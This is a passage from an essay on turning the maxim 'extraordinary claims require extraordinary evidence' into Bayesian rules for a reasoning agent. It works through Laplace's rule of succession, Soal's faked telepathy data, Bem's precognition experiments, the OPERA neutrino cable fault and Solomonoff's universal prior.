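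All four conditions correctly reject the friend's claim. The condition that Earman attributes to Price and the condition P(M) > f also reject the newspaper's report, even though it is 99% likely to be true. The two conditions that get both cases right are theorems of probability, so they hold for reports of bus times as well as reports of miracles. Hume's maxim therefore seems to be either true of every claim or false of lottery results.

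At least one of the true versions is still useful to a programmer. An agent can apply Gillies's condition by working out how often such a report would be made falsely and comparing that with the prior. It can't use Earman's condition, because it would need to know the posterior first. Millican (2013) calls Earman's treatment of the maxim "somewhat uncharitable", and he has a point, since Hume at least saw that the probability of a false report was the figure to compare. Nygaard, however, holds that no mathematical interpretation of the maxim has produced a useful formula.

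Laplace showed when Hume's assumption about testimony is safe. In his chapter on testimony, he imagines a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. If the witness says that number 79 was drawn from an urn holding the numbers 1 to 1,000, the report is 90% likely to be true, provided that a false report could name any other number. If the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness says that the white one was drawn, the report is less than 1% likely to be true, even though both events had a prior of one in 1,000. With only two colours, a witness who misreports a black draw always says "white". The condition P(M) > f works for the balls but not for the numbers. Many miracle reports resemble the ball case, since there is only one way to be wrong about whether a dead man rose.

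### How improbable is a first exception?

An agent also needs a value for P(M) when the event has never happened before. According to Apologetics315's *Book Review* (2013), Earman thinks Hume would use the "straight rule", which takes the observed frequency as the probability. If every known A has been a B, the probability that the next A will be a B is 1, so a first exception has a prior of zero. Hume's argument would then succeed too easily, because nobody could ever learn that a supposed law has exceptions.

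Laplace's rule of succession gives a less extreme answer. Let f now stand for the unknown frequency of exceptions. As in Kipping and Wright's survey, every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start, so n regular cases in a row have a probability of 1/(n + 1). The probability of n regular cases followed by an exception is the average of f × (1 − f)ⁿ, which is 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)]. Dividing the second by the first gives:

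P(next case is an exception | n regular cases) = 1/(n + 2)

After a million pieces of lead have fallen, the probability that the next one will float is about one in a million. This is low, but 20 bits of evidence would raise it to even odds. A single good observation could supply that much evidence, whereas Deming wanted a million and one observations.

The rule gives a probability of only about one half that the next million pieces of lead will all fall, and this probability approaches zero as the number of future pieces grows. An agent that uses the rule is therefore certain from the start that lead obeys no exact law, which is as dogmatic as Hume's certainty that it does. The agent can avoid this by treating "there are no exceptions" as a separate hypothesis, as Kipping and Wright did with "there is no life". Suppose it gives that hypothesis a starting probability of one half. After n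 regular cases, the probability that exceptions are possible has fallen to 1/(n + 2). If they are possible, the probability that the next case is one is also 1/(n + 2). The overall probability that the next case is an exception is the product, 1/(n + 2)², which is about one in a trillion after a million pieces of lead. With the same observations, a report of floating lead now needs about 40 bits of evidence instead of 20.

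Laplace applied his counting rule to the sunrise, then remarked that another sunrise is far more probable for someone who understands what causes day and night. The claim that the sun won't rise tomorrow conflicts with everything we know about the motion of the Earth, and the count of past sunrises is a small part of that knowledge.

### When is a claim its own evidence?

In January 2007 the economist Robin Hanson argued that extraordinary claims usually *are* extraordinary evidence. He used "claim" to mean the act of asserting something. People seldom say very surprising things without good reason, so when someone does, that is strong evidence that what they said is true. If a colleague with no history of lying arrives late and says that a tree fell on her car, we believe her even though trees rarely fall on cars, because people rarely make up such a story.

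Hanson thought the maxim was useful only where people make extreme claims too easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who shared a blog with him, thought it was about claims with very low priors. He replied in *Some Claims Are Just Too Extraordinary* that he would not believe someone who said their coffee was disobeying the conservation of angular momentum, but that he might believe the same report in *Physics Today* with at least three replications. He knew of nobody who had ever lied about such a thing, so he considered the statement strong evidence, but not nearly strong enough. Hanson answered that it was misleading to blame the hypothesis when the more basic problem was that some people are too gullible about some extreme claims.

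Saying that the prior is too low and saying that the witness's false-report rate is too high for that prior describe the same shortfall, so the choice between them doesn't change the posterior probability. It does affect what to do next, because a better witness will solve the problem unless the prior is so low that even the best one available would not be sufficient.

A simple example shows where Hanson's argument holds and where it stops holding. Suppose events come in ten levels of rarity. Those at the first level happen once in ten opportunities, and each further level is ten times rarer, down to once in ten billion. A man always reports what he sees, except on one occasion in 10,000, when he is confused and reports something that has not happened. His false report is equally likely to be of any level, so he falsely reports an event of any given level once in 100,000 occasions.

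| How often the event happens | Odds that his report is true |
|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 | 100 to 1 |
| Once in 100,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Once in 100 million | 1 to 1,000 |

Hanson is right about the more common events, for which the man's word is enough. Yudkowsky is right about the rarer ones, because true reports keep getting rarer while false ones do not. Hanson's argument therefore works only if false claims become rarer at least as fast as true ones. This holds for a newspaper printing lottery numbers, since a bigger lottery makes each particular misprint less likely, but not for a person who sometimes hallucinates.

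Hanson's own model, in *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, makes the opposite assumption about errors. He imagines somebody who gets an imperfect signal about the size of the next disaster and announces an estimate. The speaker gains attention by predicting a bigger disaster, loses by being inaccurate, and pursues these interests imperfectly. Hanson measures disaster size on a logarithmic scale and assumes that errors on it follow a bell curve. A listener should then reduce the estimate because the speaker wants attention and because big disasters are rarer than small ones. Together, these reasons reduce every estimate by the same factor, however large the claim. If that factor is ten, we should treat a forecast of 10,000 deaths as 1,000 and a forecast of ten million as one million.

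This result assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones extremely rare. A speaker who occasionally says something wildly wrong would need a different correction, one that discounts the largest claims almost entirely. Hanson seems to have allowed for this in *When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?*, a paper he wrote that March. He writes in the abstract that extraordinary claims from "low noise" people are extraordinary evidence, but that those from "high noise" people are more likely to be unusual noise than unusual truth. When a report passes along a chain of people, he adds, the noise grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If each person doubled it, ten people would multiply it by about a thousand, so an agent that gets most of its news through long chains should take this into account.

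### The tests people use instead

Few people who call a claim extraordinary have worked out a false-report rate. They use informal tests instead, and it's worth asking what each one detects.

The crudest test of whether a claim is extraordinary is whether it sounds absurd. Absurdity measures how unfamiliar an idea is, which is only loosely connected with how probable it is. IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong* has a good counterexample, the claim that the breath you have just taken probably contains a molecule from Julius Caesar's last breath. A breath holds roughly 10²² molecules and the atmosphere holds roughly 10⁴⁴. If Caesar's breath has mixed evenly through the air, about one molecule in every 10²² comes from it, so an average breath contains about one. The claim follows from textbook facts and some arithmetic, so its prior was already high for anybody who had done the sum.

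A better test is conflict with what we already know. The NESS (2007), a sceptics' society in New England, says that this is "precisely what we mean by extraordinary". If established science is at all reliable, an idea that agrees with it is more likely to be true than one that contradicts it. But a new claim can agree with one piece of knowledge and contradict another. Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* imagines a country called Freedonia, where the average summer temperature has never gone above 30°C. Someone who knows how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, but has not looked at recent temperatures, predicts that adding enough of the gas to the air will break the record. Arbital gives priority to the deeper generalisation, the one nearer the start of the causal chain, so it counts the prediction as ordinary. This seems right, but a program would need a way to tell which generalisations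 are deeper.

Testing for conflict with existing beliefs also misses some improbable claims. In the LessWrong thread, XiXiDu complained that people combine several reasonable theories into completely absurd ideas, such as interference from another branch of the quantum universe in which advanced AI had gone badly. The person who had asked for a definition of "extraordinary" replied that such ideas sounded absurd but did not seem to contradict anything already believed. Both may have been right. If an idea depends on ten independent assumptions, each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 11%, even if none conflicts with existing beliefs. Arbital covers this case with a separate criterion, complexity or precise detail that the evidence does not yet support.

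The philosopher Paul Horwich gave a more exact account of surprise in his book *Probability and Evidence* (1982). He argued that an improbable event is surprising when it also makes us doubt our beliefs about the circumstances that produced it. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of landing heads 20 times in a row, and any particular irregular sequence of 20 tosses is just as improbable. But a two-headed coin would be certain to give 20 heads, so if the chance of having such a coin was one in 10,000 beforehand, the odds are now about 105 to 1 that we have one. No equally plausible trick would produce a particular irregular sequence. Horwich's test explains why it is suspicious if last week's lottery number is drawn again, but not if 4,711,302 is drawn. To apply the test, an agent has to know the alternative explanations and give them probabilities. An agent that had never considered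 two-headed coins would find nothing surprising in 20 heads.

XiXiDu's answer was that a claim becomes extraordinary when acting on it would mean taking inappropriate risks, but the earlier example of a shout about a deer in the road shows the problem with this. Arbital objects that a claim's consequences have no bearing on its prior, because an event isn't less likely just because it would be inconvenient for us. (Promises of enormous rewards may be an exception.) Suppose a stranger offers to rent you his apartment in New York for $2,000 a month. He may be lying to get the money, which makes his word weaker evidence, but owning an apartment in New York is not extraordinary. You need stronger evidence of an ordinary kind, such as proof of ownership. Similarly, someone buying a house in San Francisco pays a third party to check the title because a mistake would be expensive, even if the seller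 very probably owns the house.

### Two claims that Thorstad calls extraordinary

In *Epistemics*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) uses the maxim to criticise effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. He begins with claims that "most observers regard as extraordinary", including the claim that humanity faces a very high risk of extinction or similar catastrophe. Later he says that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence because they are unlikely. Being widely regarded as extraordinary and being unlikely are different criteria, and his two main examples show why the difference matters.

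Hanson's argument about UFOs is one example. He wrote that people around the world have reported more than 100,000 sightings since 1940, that about 5% are hard to explain, and that at least a thousand of those involve objects with amazing abilities. He considered four explanations: mistakes, lies and hoaxes, secret groups on Earth, and secret groups from elsewhere. He decided that mistakes could explain only a modest fraction of the thousand, because most of those mistakes would have to be close to "gross incompetence", and that hoaxes would take a huge conspiracy. He therefore gave substantial weight to the last two. Thorstad objects that Hanson gives no argument for dismissing mistakes, which are the usual explanation for reports of ghosts and Bigfoot.

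Thorstad is right about the gap, and to fill it, an error model needs the rate at which mistaken reports look strong and dramatic. If that rate is one in 100, mistakes alone would produce all thousand cases out of 100,000, and the cases would be no evidence of anything else. If it is one in 100,000, mistakes would explain only one of them. Hanson's remark about incompetence suggests that he thinks the rate is low, but neither he nor Thorstad estimates it. We could estimate it by taking sightings that investigators later traced to a planet or a balloon and counting how many had looked just as impressive at first. We should also expect trouble here by Hanson's own theory, since UFOs are an interesting topic and many of the reports have passed through several people.

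The other example is Yudkowsky's claim that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy before 2013 cost the country trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky is not an economist and had relied on economics blogs. He later said that events had proved him right, because Japan's economy had been trending downward and then grew by 2.3% after the bank loosened its policy. Thorstad cites Matthew Barnett, who checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession, and that the trend didn't visibly change afterwards. Scott Sumner, the blogger Yudkowsky had relied on, thought that the looser policy had helped but that "trillions" seemed excessive.

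Barnett's criticism does not need the maxim. If growth would have looked much the same under the old policy, then seeing it gives a likelihood ratio close to 1, which would be poor support even for an ordinary claim. Thorstad grants that governments' economic policies are sometimes badly wrong, so this claim's prior must be far higher than that of alien visitors. It seems extraordinary because an amateur was contradicting experts. That is a reason to check the source's reliability by asking how often amateurs are right when they contradict a central bank. Putting UFOs and monetary policy in one category makes both look equally far-fetched and hides that they need different kinds of checking.

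### An error model for each source

An agent can't reliably identify extraordinary claims by checking them against a list of strange topics, such as ghosts, telepathy and perpetual motion. It would accept the friend's lottery win and the stranger's apartment without the checking they need, because neither topic is strange. It would also have demanded more evidence for the reports of stones falling from the sky, however good the witnesses were.

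Earman sets two requirements that a list cannot meet. An adequate theory must allow that evidence could establish a UFO landing or a resurrection, and it must also conclude that most or all of the actual reports deserve little belief. He doubts that any simple test can sort the reports. His example is Larry Kusche's book on the Bermuda Triangle, which examines the mysterious disappearances one at a time and finds, for instance, that people on another ship had seen the *Raifuku Maru* sink in a violent storm.

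For each source, the agent needs the probability of every report the source might make, given each possible state of the world. The newspaper prints the true number with probability 99%, and the remaining 1% is divided among the other numbers, with a larger share for last week's. For the friend, the agent needs to know how often non-winners say they have won. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough, since Laplace's witness was right nine times in ten in both his examples.

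Some of these probabilities can come from a source's record. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* extends its model to cases where earlier reports of the uncommon event have turned out to be false. When ordinary reports are numerous enough, the probability that the next uncommon report is true is about 1/(k + 2), where k is the number of known false reports. That probability is 0.5 with no known false reports, 0.2 with three, and about 0.02 with 50. This is Laplace's rule of succession again, applied to reports instead of events. The paper concludes that a few false reports do not have much effect, but that thousands of them would have a very large one.

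The subject of a claim still matters in this calculation because it helps the agent estimate how often people are wrong about that kind of thing. Someone who is reliable about train times may be unreliable about ghosts, so the agent should estimate her reliability on each subject separately if it has enough cases. It can then keep trusting her about trains, and trust her more about ghosts if her claims about them begin to prove correct.

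## When does more evidence stop helping?

More evidence may never settle a question, even for an agent with a good error model for every source. The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained why, using a telepathy experiment whose results were far too good to be luck.

### Mrs Stewart's 37,100 guesses

In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematician at the University of London, tested whether people could guess cards that someone else was looking at. There were five kinds of card, so a guess should be right one time in five by chance. One of his subjects, Gloria Stewart, made 37,100 guesses. Chance predicts about 7,420 hits, with a standard deviation of 77, and she got 9,410. That is 25.8 standard deviations above what chance predicts, although Jaynes (2003) grants in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his probability textbook, that a success rate of 25.4% may not look sensational.

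If only chance was at work, the probability of exactly 9,410 hits is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁹. If Mrs Stewart was telepathic to just the extent that she would guess right 25.36% of the time, it is about 0.005. The likelihood ratio is about 10¹³⁶, or 450 bits, whereas the newspaper's lottery report carried 30. Someone who considered only these two hypotheses, and whose prior for telepathy was not especially small, would end with a probability that has over 100 nines after the decimal point. (A programmer should avoid the usual bell-curve approximation here. This far from the average, it exaggerates the ratio by more than eight orders of magnitude.)

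The comparison slightly favors telepathy, because Jaynes chose the figure of 25.36% after seeing the score. If a telepath's success rate could instead be anything from 20% to 100%, with every value equally likely, the probability of exactly 9,410 hits is about one in 30,000, which takes seven bits off the total. Soal also had many chances to find a striking pattern. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, by 1939 he had tested more than 160 people in over 128,000 trials and found nothing. A colleague then suggested comparing each guess with the cards before and after the intended one, which produced two statistically significant cases. The statistician Diaconis (1978) says that it is often unclear which outcomes should count in such experiments, and that a second experiment can sometimes solve this problem. But even a thousand ways of finding a striking pattern would remove only ten more bits,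 so luck still can't explain the score.

Jaynes still did not believe in Mrs Stewart's telepathy. Somebody might have kept the records badly, she might have used a mirror that nobody noticed, or the experimenters might have left out her bad days or invented the data. He calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. He thinks there are perhaps 100 such explanations that are not too far-fetched, and that each could produce the reported data about as easily as telepathy could. He considers each of them more probable beforehand than telepathy, but even if they were only equally probable, the posterior probability of telepathy could not exceed 1 in 101.

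Jaynes put his own prior for telepathy at one in ten billion. He used a method from the statistician I. J. Good, in which you imagine a result that would leave you undecided and work backwards to your prior. If the data would have to favor telepathy by ten billion to one to leave you undecided, your prior must be about one in ten billion. This method could help a programmer get a prior from an expert, but the expert has to pretend that telepathy and chance are the only possibilities. Otherwise, as Jaynes found, no number of correct guesses might be enough to leave the expert undecided.

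The suspicion of Soal turned out to be justified. In the 1970s the statistician Betty Markwick used a computer to examine his data and, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Betty Markwick*, found that extra digits had probably been inserted to create false hits. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* calls the case the most serious fraud in the history of parapsychology. The sheets she examined came from experiments with another star subject, Basil Shackleton, according to the Society for Psychical Research's *Dr Soal*. Her findings don't directly prove that Soal faked Mrs Stewart's results, but they make it much more probable, since he was responsible for both series.

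### Deriving the ceiling

We can calculate how far Mrs Stewart's guesses should move an agent. Suppose that the claim has prior p, that a rival explanation has prior d, and that each gives the evidence the same probability L. Everything else, which here means chance, gives it a probability L₀. Then:

P(claim | E) = pL / [pL + dL + (1 − p − d)L₀] ≤ p / (p + d)

More evidence can make the last term in the denominator as small as we like, but it cannot change the ratio of p to d. If telepathy has a prior of one in a trillion and deception has a prior of one in ten thousand, the agent's probability for telepathy cannot rise above about one in a hundred million. The table shows how quickly it approaches that limit, assuming that Mrs Stewart guessed correctly at the same rate throughout.

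| Guesses | Bits against chance | Probability of deception | Probability of telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1,000 | 12 | 32% | about 1 in 300 million |
| 2,000 | 24 | 99.96% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 37,100 | 450 | nearly 100% | about 1 in 100 million |

Mrs Stewart's last 35,000 guesses didn't help the agent, because they provided over 400 bits of evidence against an explanation that it had already abandoned.

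In the table, the probability of telepathy rises by a factor of 10,000, so Jaynes slightly overstates the case when he writes that sensational data have the opposite effect to the one intended. But almost all the probability that chance loses goes to deception, so an observer would see the agent becoming convinced of fraud. The probability of telepathy would fall only if the data were more probable under deception than under telepathy.

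The agent can also use the ceiling to work out what evidence would help. If the evidence is k times as probable under the claim as under the rival, the ceiling becomes p/(p + d/k). With these priors, k must be a hundred million before telepathy can reach even odds, so the agent needs about 27 bits of evidence for telepathy over deception, and none of the 450 bits against chance count towards them.

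A sceptic could abuse this argument by raising d, the prior probability of deception, whenever the evidence improves. Someone who sets d at one in ten thousand should say so in advance, along with what a deceiver could and could not have produced. Without those limits, deception can explain away anything, including true reports. Jaynes accepts that people who reason correctly will sometimes disbelieve a person who is telling the truth.

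### When witnesses agree too well

The same difficulty arises when many sources support a claim. If ten independent witnesses each supply a likelihood ratio of 100, together they supply 10²⁰. Now suppose there is a probability c, whether or not the claim is true, that one common fault would make all ten say the same thing. They may have read the same false story or used the same broken instrument. Then:

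P(all the reports | not-H) ≥ c

The probability of the reports if the claim is true is at most 1, so the joint likelihood ratio is at most 1/c. If c is one in 1,000, ten witnesses together supply no more than ten bits, and two would supply most of that. In the earlier example, four tests made a one-in-a-million claim 99% likely. With a one-in-1,000 risk that a common fault produces every pass, no number of those tests could raise the claim's probability above about one in 1,000.

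More agreement can even make a claim less probable. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed police line-ups in which each witness looks for the culprit among six people. They took their error rates from an experiment with staged crimes. Witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and the authors estimated that they would pick an innocent one about 13% of the time. The authors then assumed that something may have biased the line-up, for instance because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In that case each witness picks him 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from a 50% probability of guilt, their model gives these results when every witness picks the suspect:

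| Witnesses | Probability of guilt with no risk of bias | Probability of guilt with a 1% risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.0% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 58.5% |
| 23 | nearly 100% | 50.0% |

If there is a 1% risk that the line-up is biased, unanimous witnesses can never make guilt 95% probable. The probability of guilt eventually falls as more witnesses agree, because memory is too poor for many witnesses to be unanimous in a fair line-up. Ten witnesses would all pick out a guilty man in only about 1 in 700 fair line-ups, but they would all pick the suspect in about 35% of biased ones. If seven of the ten pick him and three don't, the same model gives a 99.5% probability of guilt, because a biased line-up would rarely produce three dissenters.

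Gunn and colleagues use this to defend a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant if all of them found him guilty. The Talmud's own explanation is that the court must postpone sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues' statistics may not apply to such a court, since judges who discuss a case are not independent, as they acknowledge. For their line-up figures, they also assume that a bias affects every witness equally.

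More evidence of the same kind can still be useful if the rival explanation makes even slightly different predictions. Gunn and colleagues show this with a Roman pot that was made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in the clay is right 70% of the time, but some potters added the element, and their pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. A long run of positive results then moves the probability of a British origin back towards 50%. If the test still worked slightly on pots with the added element, the probability would fall at first and later rise towards certainty, because each further result would give the agent some evidence of where the pot was made.

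Their last example is cryptographic software, which often needs large prime numbers and checks them with a test that wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. Repeating the test 64 times should reduce the risk to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a random memory error could change the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the probability of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that stays in ordinary memory for a month. After about 21 repetitions, the memory error is the larger risk, and the remaining 43 repetitions barely reduce the total. Error-correcting memory would help far more. An agent running on such a computer has to include hardware errors in its error model, or it will report more confidence than it can justify.

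### Precognition at Cornell

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published *Feeling the Future*, which reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one, 100 Cornell University students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which had a picture behind it. The computer chose the position only after the student had guessed. When the picture was erotic, students were right 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

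Statisticians disagreed about how strong this evidence was. E.-J. Wagenmakers and three colleagues reanalysed ten of Bem's tests with a standard Bayesian method. Only one favoured precognition substantially, by about 6 to 1, while three favoured chance by more than 3 to 1 and the other six were inconclusive. Bem and two statisticians replied that this analysis assumed unrealistically large effects. They assumed smaller ones, combined the experiments, and got a ratio of about 13,700 to 1 for precognition. Jeffrey Rouder and Richard Morey did their own combined analysis and got about 40 to 1 at most. So an agent's programmer would have to decide how large an effect to expect if precognition is real, which no theory specifies.

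All three analyses compared precognition with chance, but flexible research methods were a stronger rival explanation. *False-Positive Psychology*, published the same year by Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, showed how easily researchers can produce significant results by accident. They simulated experiments with no real effect in which the researcher could choose between two measures, add participants after looking at the results, control for sex, or drop a condition. Using all these freedoms raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 61%.

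With a false-positive rate of 5%, chance would produce at least eight significant results in nine experiments about once in three billion attempts. With the 61% rate that very flexible analysis can produce, it would do so about 8% of the time. If precognition were real and each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting it, at least eight would succeed about 44% of the time. The results therefore favour precognition over chance at the 5% rate by more than a billion to one, but over very flexible analysis by only five or six to one. This doesn't establish that Bem analysed his data so flexibly, but an agent would need to know whether he did before it could use his results.

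More experiments of the same kind did not resolve this. In 2015 Bem, Patrizio Tressoldi (the psychologist who had called the maxim central to science) and two colleagues combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a likelihood ratio of about five billion to one for precognition. At face value, this would raise Jaynes's prior of one in ten billion to about one in three. But researchers can analyse 90 experiments as flexibly as nine, and laboratories that find nothing are less likely to publish.

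The Transparent Psi Project, which Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues reported in 2023, was designed to deal with these explanations. A panel that included supporters and critics of Bem's claim agreed on how to repeat the experiment with the curtains. The researchers registered the analysis beforehand, the software uploaded each result to a public archive as it came in, and outside auditors monitored the work. More than 2,000 people made almost 38,000 guesses about the erotic pictures and were right 49.89% of the time. If we compare chance with Bem's original rate of about 53.1%, these data favour chance by roughly 10³³ to 1. They provide much less evidence about whether there is an effect too small for anyone to have noticed.

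A believer could reply that precognition doesn't work in front of auditors. Kipping and Wright describe a similar problem with aliens, who could cause almost anything we observe and hide from any search. A hypothesis this flexible avoids refutation, but its probability is spread across all the results it allows, so no particular result can support it very strongly.

A new success can also make a claim less probable, even if the experiment was sound. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that this happens under some conditions in a model where the numbers of successful weak and strong experiments depend on how much interest people have taken in a hypothesis. This makes sense if the new success was weak. Many weak results suggest that many people have looked, and if the effect were real, one of them should have found stronger evidence by now.

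### Neutrinos faster than light

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy 60.7 nanoseconds faster than light would have. The team gave a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4. Together these made it a six-sigma result, which chance alone should produce about once in a billion experiments. The team had recorded more than 15,000 neutrinos over three years.

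Physicists had good reason to assign a low prior to neutrinos travelling faster than light. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away arrived within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. They had much less energy than OPERA's neutrinos, so this evidence wasn't conclusive. The OPERA team did not claim to have overturned physics, and asked other physicists to look for a mistake.

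One suspected error was in how the team matched the neutrinos to the long proton pulses that produced them. CERN then sent very short pulses so the team could time each neutrino individually. Twenty neutrinos arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average, with a statistical uncertainty of only 3.7 nanoseconds. This was a good test for the suspected error and ruled it out, but it used the same clocks and cables as the original measurement.

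Early in 2012 the team found that a fibre-optic cable was not properly connected. The bad connection had delayed a timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos seem early. A clock that ran slightly fast had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. ICARUS, a separate experiment in the same laboratory, timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses and found that they had travelled at the speed of light, within measurement uncertainty.

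Lyons describes a useful check suggested by the physicist Bob Cousins, which is to ask how much larger the systematic uncertainty would have to be to bring a result down to five sigma, and whether an error of that size is plausible. For OPERA, it would have to be 10 nanoseconds instead of 7.4, which seems plausible. The real fault, a loose cable, caused an error about ten times the stated uncertainty. A higher threshold would not have caught it. With an unlimited number of neutrinos, the statistical uncertainty would have disappeared but the cable error would have remained, and the result would have reached 8.2 sigma, enough to pass the threshold Lyons suggested for this claim.

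### Test the claim against its best rival

These cases suggest a more exact rule than demanding a lot of evidence. An agent should find the most probable rival explanation and look for evidence that the claim predicts much better than that rival does. Once such evidence has made the rival improbable, the agent should do the same with the next most probable one. For Mrs Stewart, this would have meant letting someone who distrusted Soal prepare the cards and keep the records. For the neutrinos, it meant checking the clocks and cables and timing the same beam with another detector.

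Jaynes had to follow this rule himself. He and his student G. L. Bretthorst developed a way to analyse signals that was orders of magnitude better than the usual methods. If they had claimed a 50% improvement, he says, people would have believed them immediately, but readers thought it more probable that they were charlatans. Jaynes and Bretthorst persuaded them by giving away the programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves. A hundred more examples chosen by Bretthorst would have been less convincing, because a charlatan could have supplied those too.

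Reports of stones falling from the sky had a similar history. Jaynes recounts that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed them as folklore, and that a fall at L'Aigle in France in 1803 changed their minds, including Laplace's. The fall left fragments that the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot and other scientists could study. Ignorance and exaggeration could explain another villager's story more easily than they could explain these fragments.

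A program can apply this rule if it has a list of rival explanations, with a probability and a set of predictions for each. It can then calculate which available test would best separate the claim from its leading rival, but the true explanation may not be on the list.

### Rivals nobody has thought of

In 1906, Percival Lowell wrote that Mars was certainly inhabited, based on the straight lines, or "canals", that he saw through his telescope. Kipping and Wright list this among several confident claims of alien life that later failed. The lines were mostly an optical illusion, but an astronomer who had ruled out rivers, cracks and vegetation might have thought that engineers were the only explanation left. The problem behind Kipping and Wright's Alien Hunter's Criterion is that the true explanation may be one nobody has considered.

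The usual solution is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of", and give it some probability u. The programmer must decide how well this hypothesis predicts the evidence, but an explanation that nobody has described makes no predictions. The most cautious choice is to assume that the unknown explanation would have produced exactly what the agent observed. If the claim's prior probability is p, the experiment then can't raise it above p/(p + u). For example, if u is one in 1,000 and p is one in a trillion, a single experiment can't raise the claim's probability above about one in a billion, however well the scientists do it.

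A cautious agent of this kind could still learn surprising things by combining different methods. Suppose each method has a one-in-1,000 chance of an unknown fault, and the faults are independent. Each method can then supply about ten bits of evidence, and four of them could bring a one-in-a-trillion claim to even odds. Repeating one method would not have this effect, because the same unknown fault might affect every repetition. Different methods may also share faults, for example if they all rely on the same clock or the same mistaken theory, so the agent would have to assign some probability to that.

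The cautious choice also overstates how well an unknown fault predicts the evidence. A timing fault might have made OPERA's neutrinos appear early or late by any amount up to a microsecond. If all those errors were equally likely, only about one fault in 100 would put the result within ten nanoseconds of a particular value. A theory that had predicted 60 nanoseconds in advance would have gained nearly seven bits of support over faults nobody had imagined. No theory had made that prediction, so the neutrino claim deserved no such credit. An agent should give more weight to precise predictions even when it cannot list the alternatives.

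The agent could estimate u by counting how many earlier surprising results in the same field turned out to have a cause that nobody had listed at the time. The estimate would be rough, because some old results are still unexplained and a new kind of experiment may have no record. Kipping and Wright advise people searching for aliens to concentrate on experiments where we know nearly all the possible natural causes, which keeps u small. An agent that has to judge any claim it is given cannot be so selective, so it needs a much longer list of explanations than any programmer could write by hand.

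## Which claims does Solomonoff's universal prior treat as extraordinary?

One way to get a long enough list of explanations is to use every possible computer program, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. In his theory, each program is a possible explanation of what an agent observes, and shorter programs have higher prior probabilities. The theory therefore provides two of the things needed to program the maxim, a hypothesis class and a number for how extraordinary a claim is. Roughly, a claim is extraordinary if expressing it adds many bits to the program.

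### A computer fed with coin flips

Suppose everything the agent observes reaches it as a string of 0s and 1s, like the signal from a digital camera. Solomonoff's method gives every such string a prior probability. It starts with a universal machine, a computer that can simulate any other computer when given the right program. We toss a fair coin repeatedly and feed the machine the results as its program, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

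The chance of tossing one particular program of L bits is one half multiplied by itself L times, or 2^−L. To get the prior of x, we add up these chances:

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts each program only up to the last bit the machine needs to print x, so it doesn't count the same program again with extra bits at the end.

Suppose only three programs on a machine print a string beginning 0101, and they are 3, 5 and 6 bits long. Then M(0101) is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/64, or about 17%. If the 3-bit and 6-bit programs print 0 next and the 5-bit program prints 1, an agent that has seen 0101 expects a 0 with probability 9/11, or about 82%. A real universal machine has infinitely many programs for every string, but the calculation has the same form. Neth points out that a string gets a higher prior if its programs are simpler and also if there are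 more of them. Some programs print 0101 then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, and one version of the prior rescales them.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a row of a thousand 9s with a random number of a thousand digits. A loop of about 30 characters, or roughly 250 bits, prints the 9s. A program for the random number has to contain all of its digits, which takes about 3,300 bits. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than longer strings.

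According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), Solomonoff's 1960 report used only the shortest description of a string, with a prior of 2^−N if that description has N digits, but this ran into technical trouble. He also came to think that every description of a string should have some weight, as it does with the coin flips. The two ideas give similar answers, because a program ten bits longer than the shortest adds only about a thousandth as much to the sum. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) gives the approximation as M(x) ≈ 2^−K(x), with an error in the exponent that grows only logarithmically.

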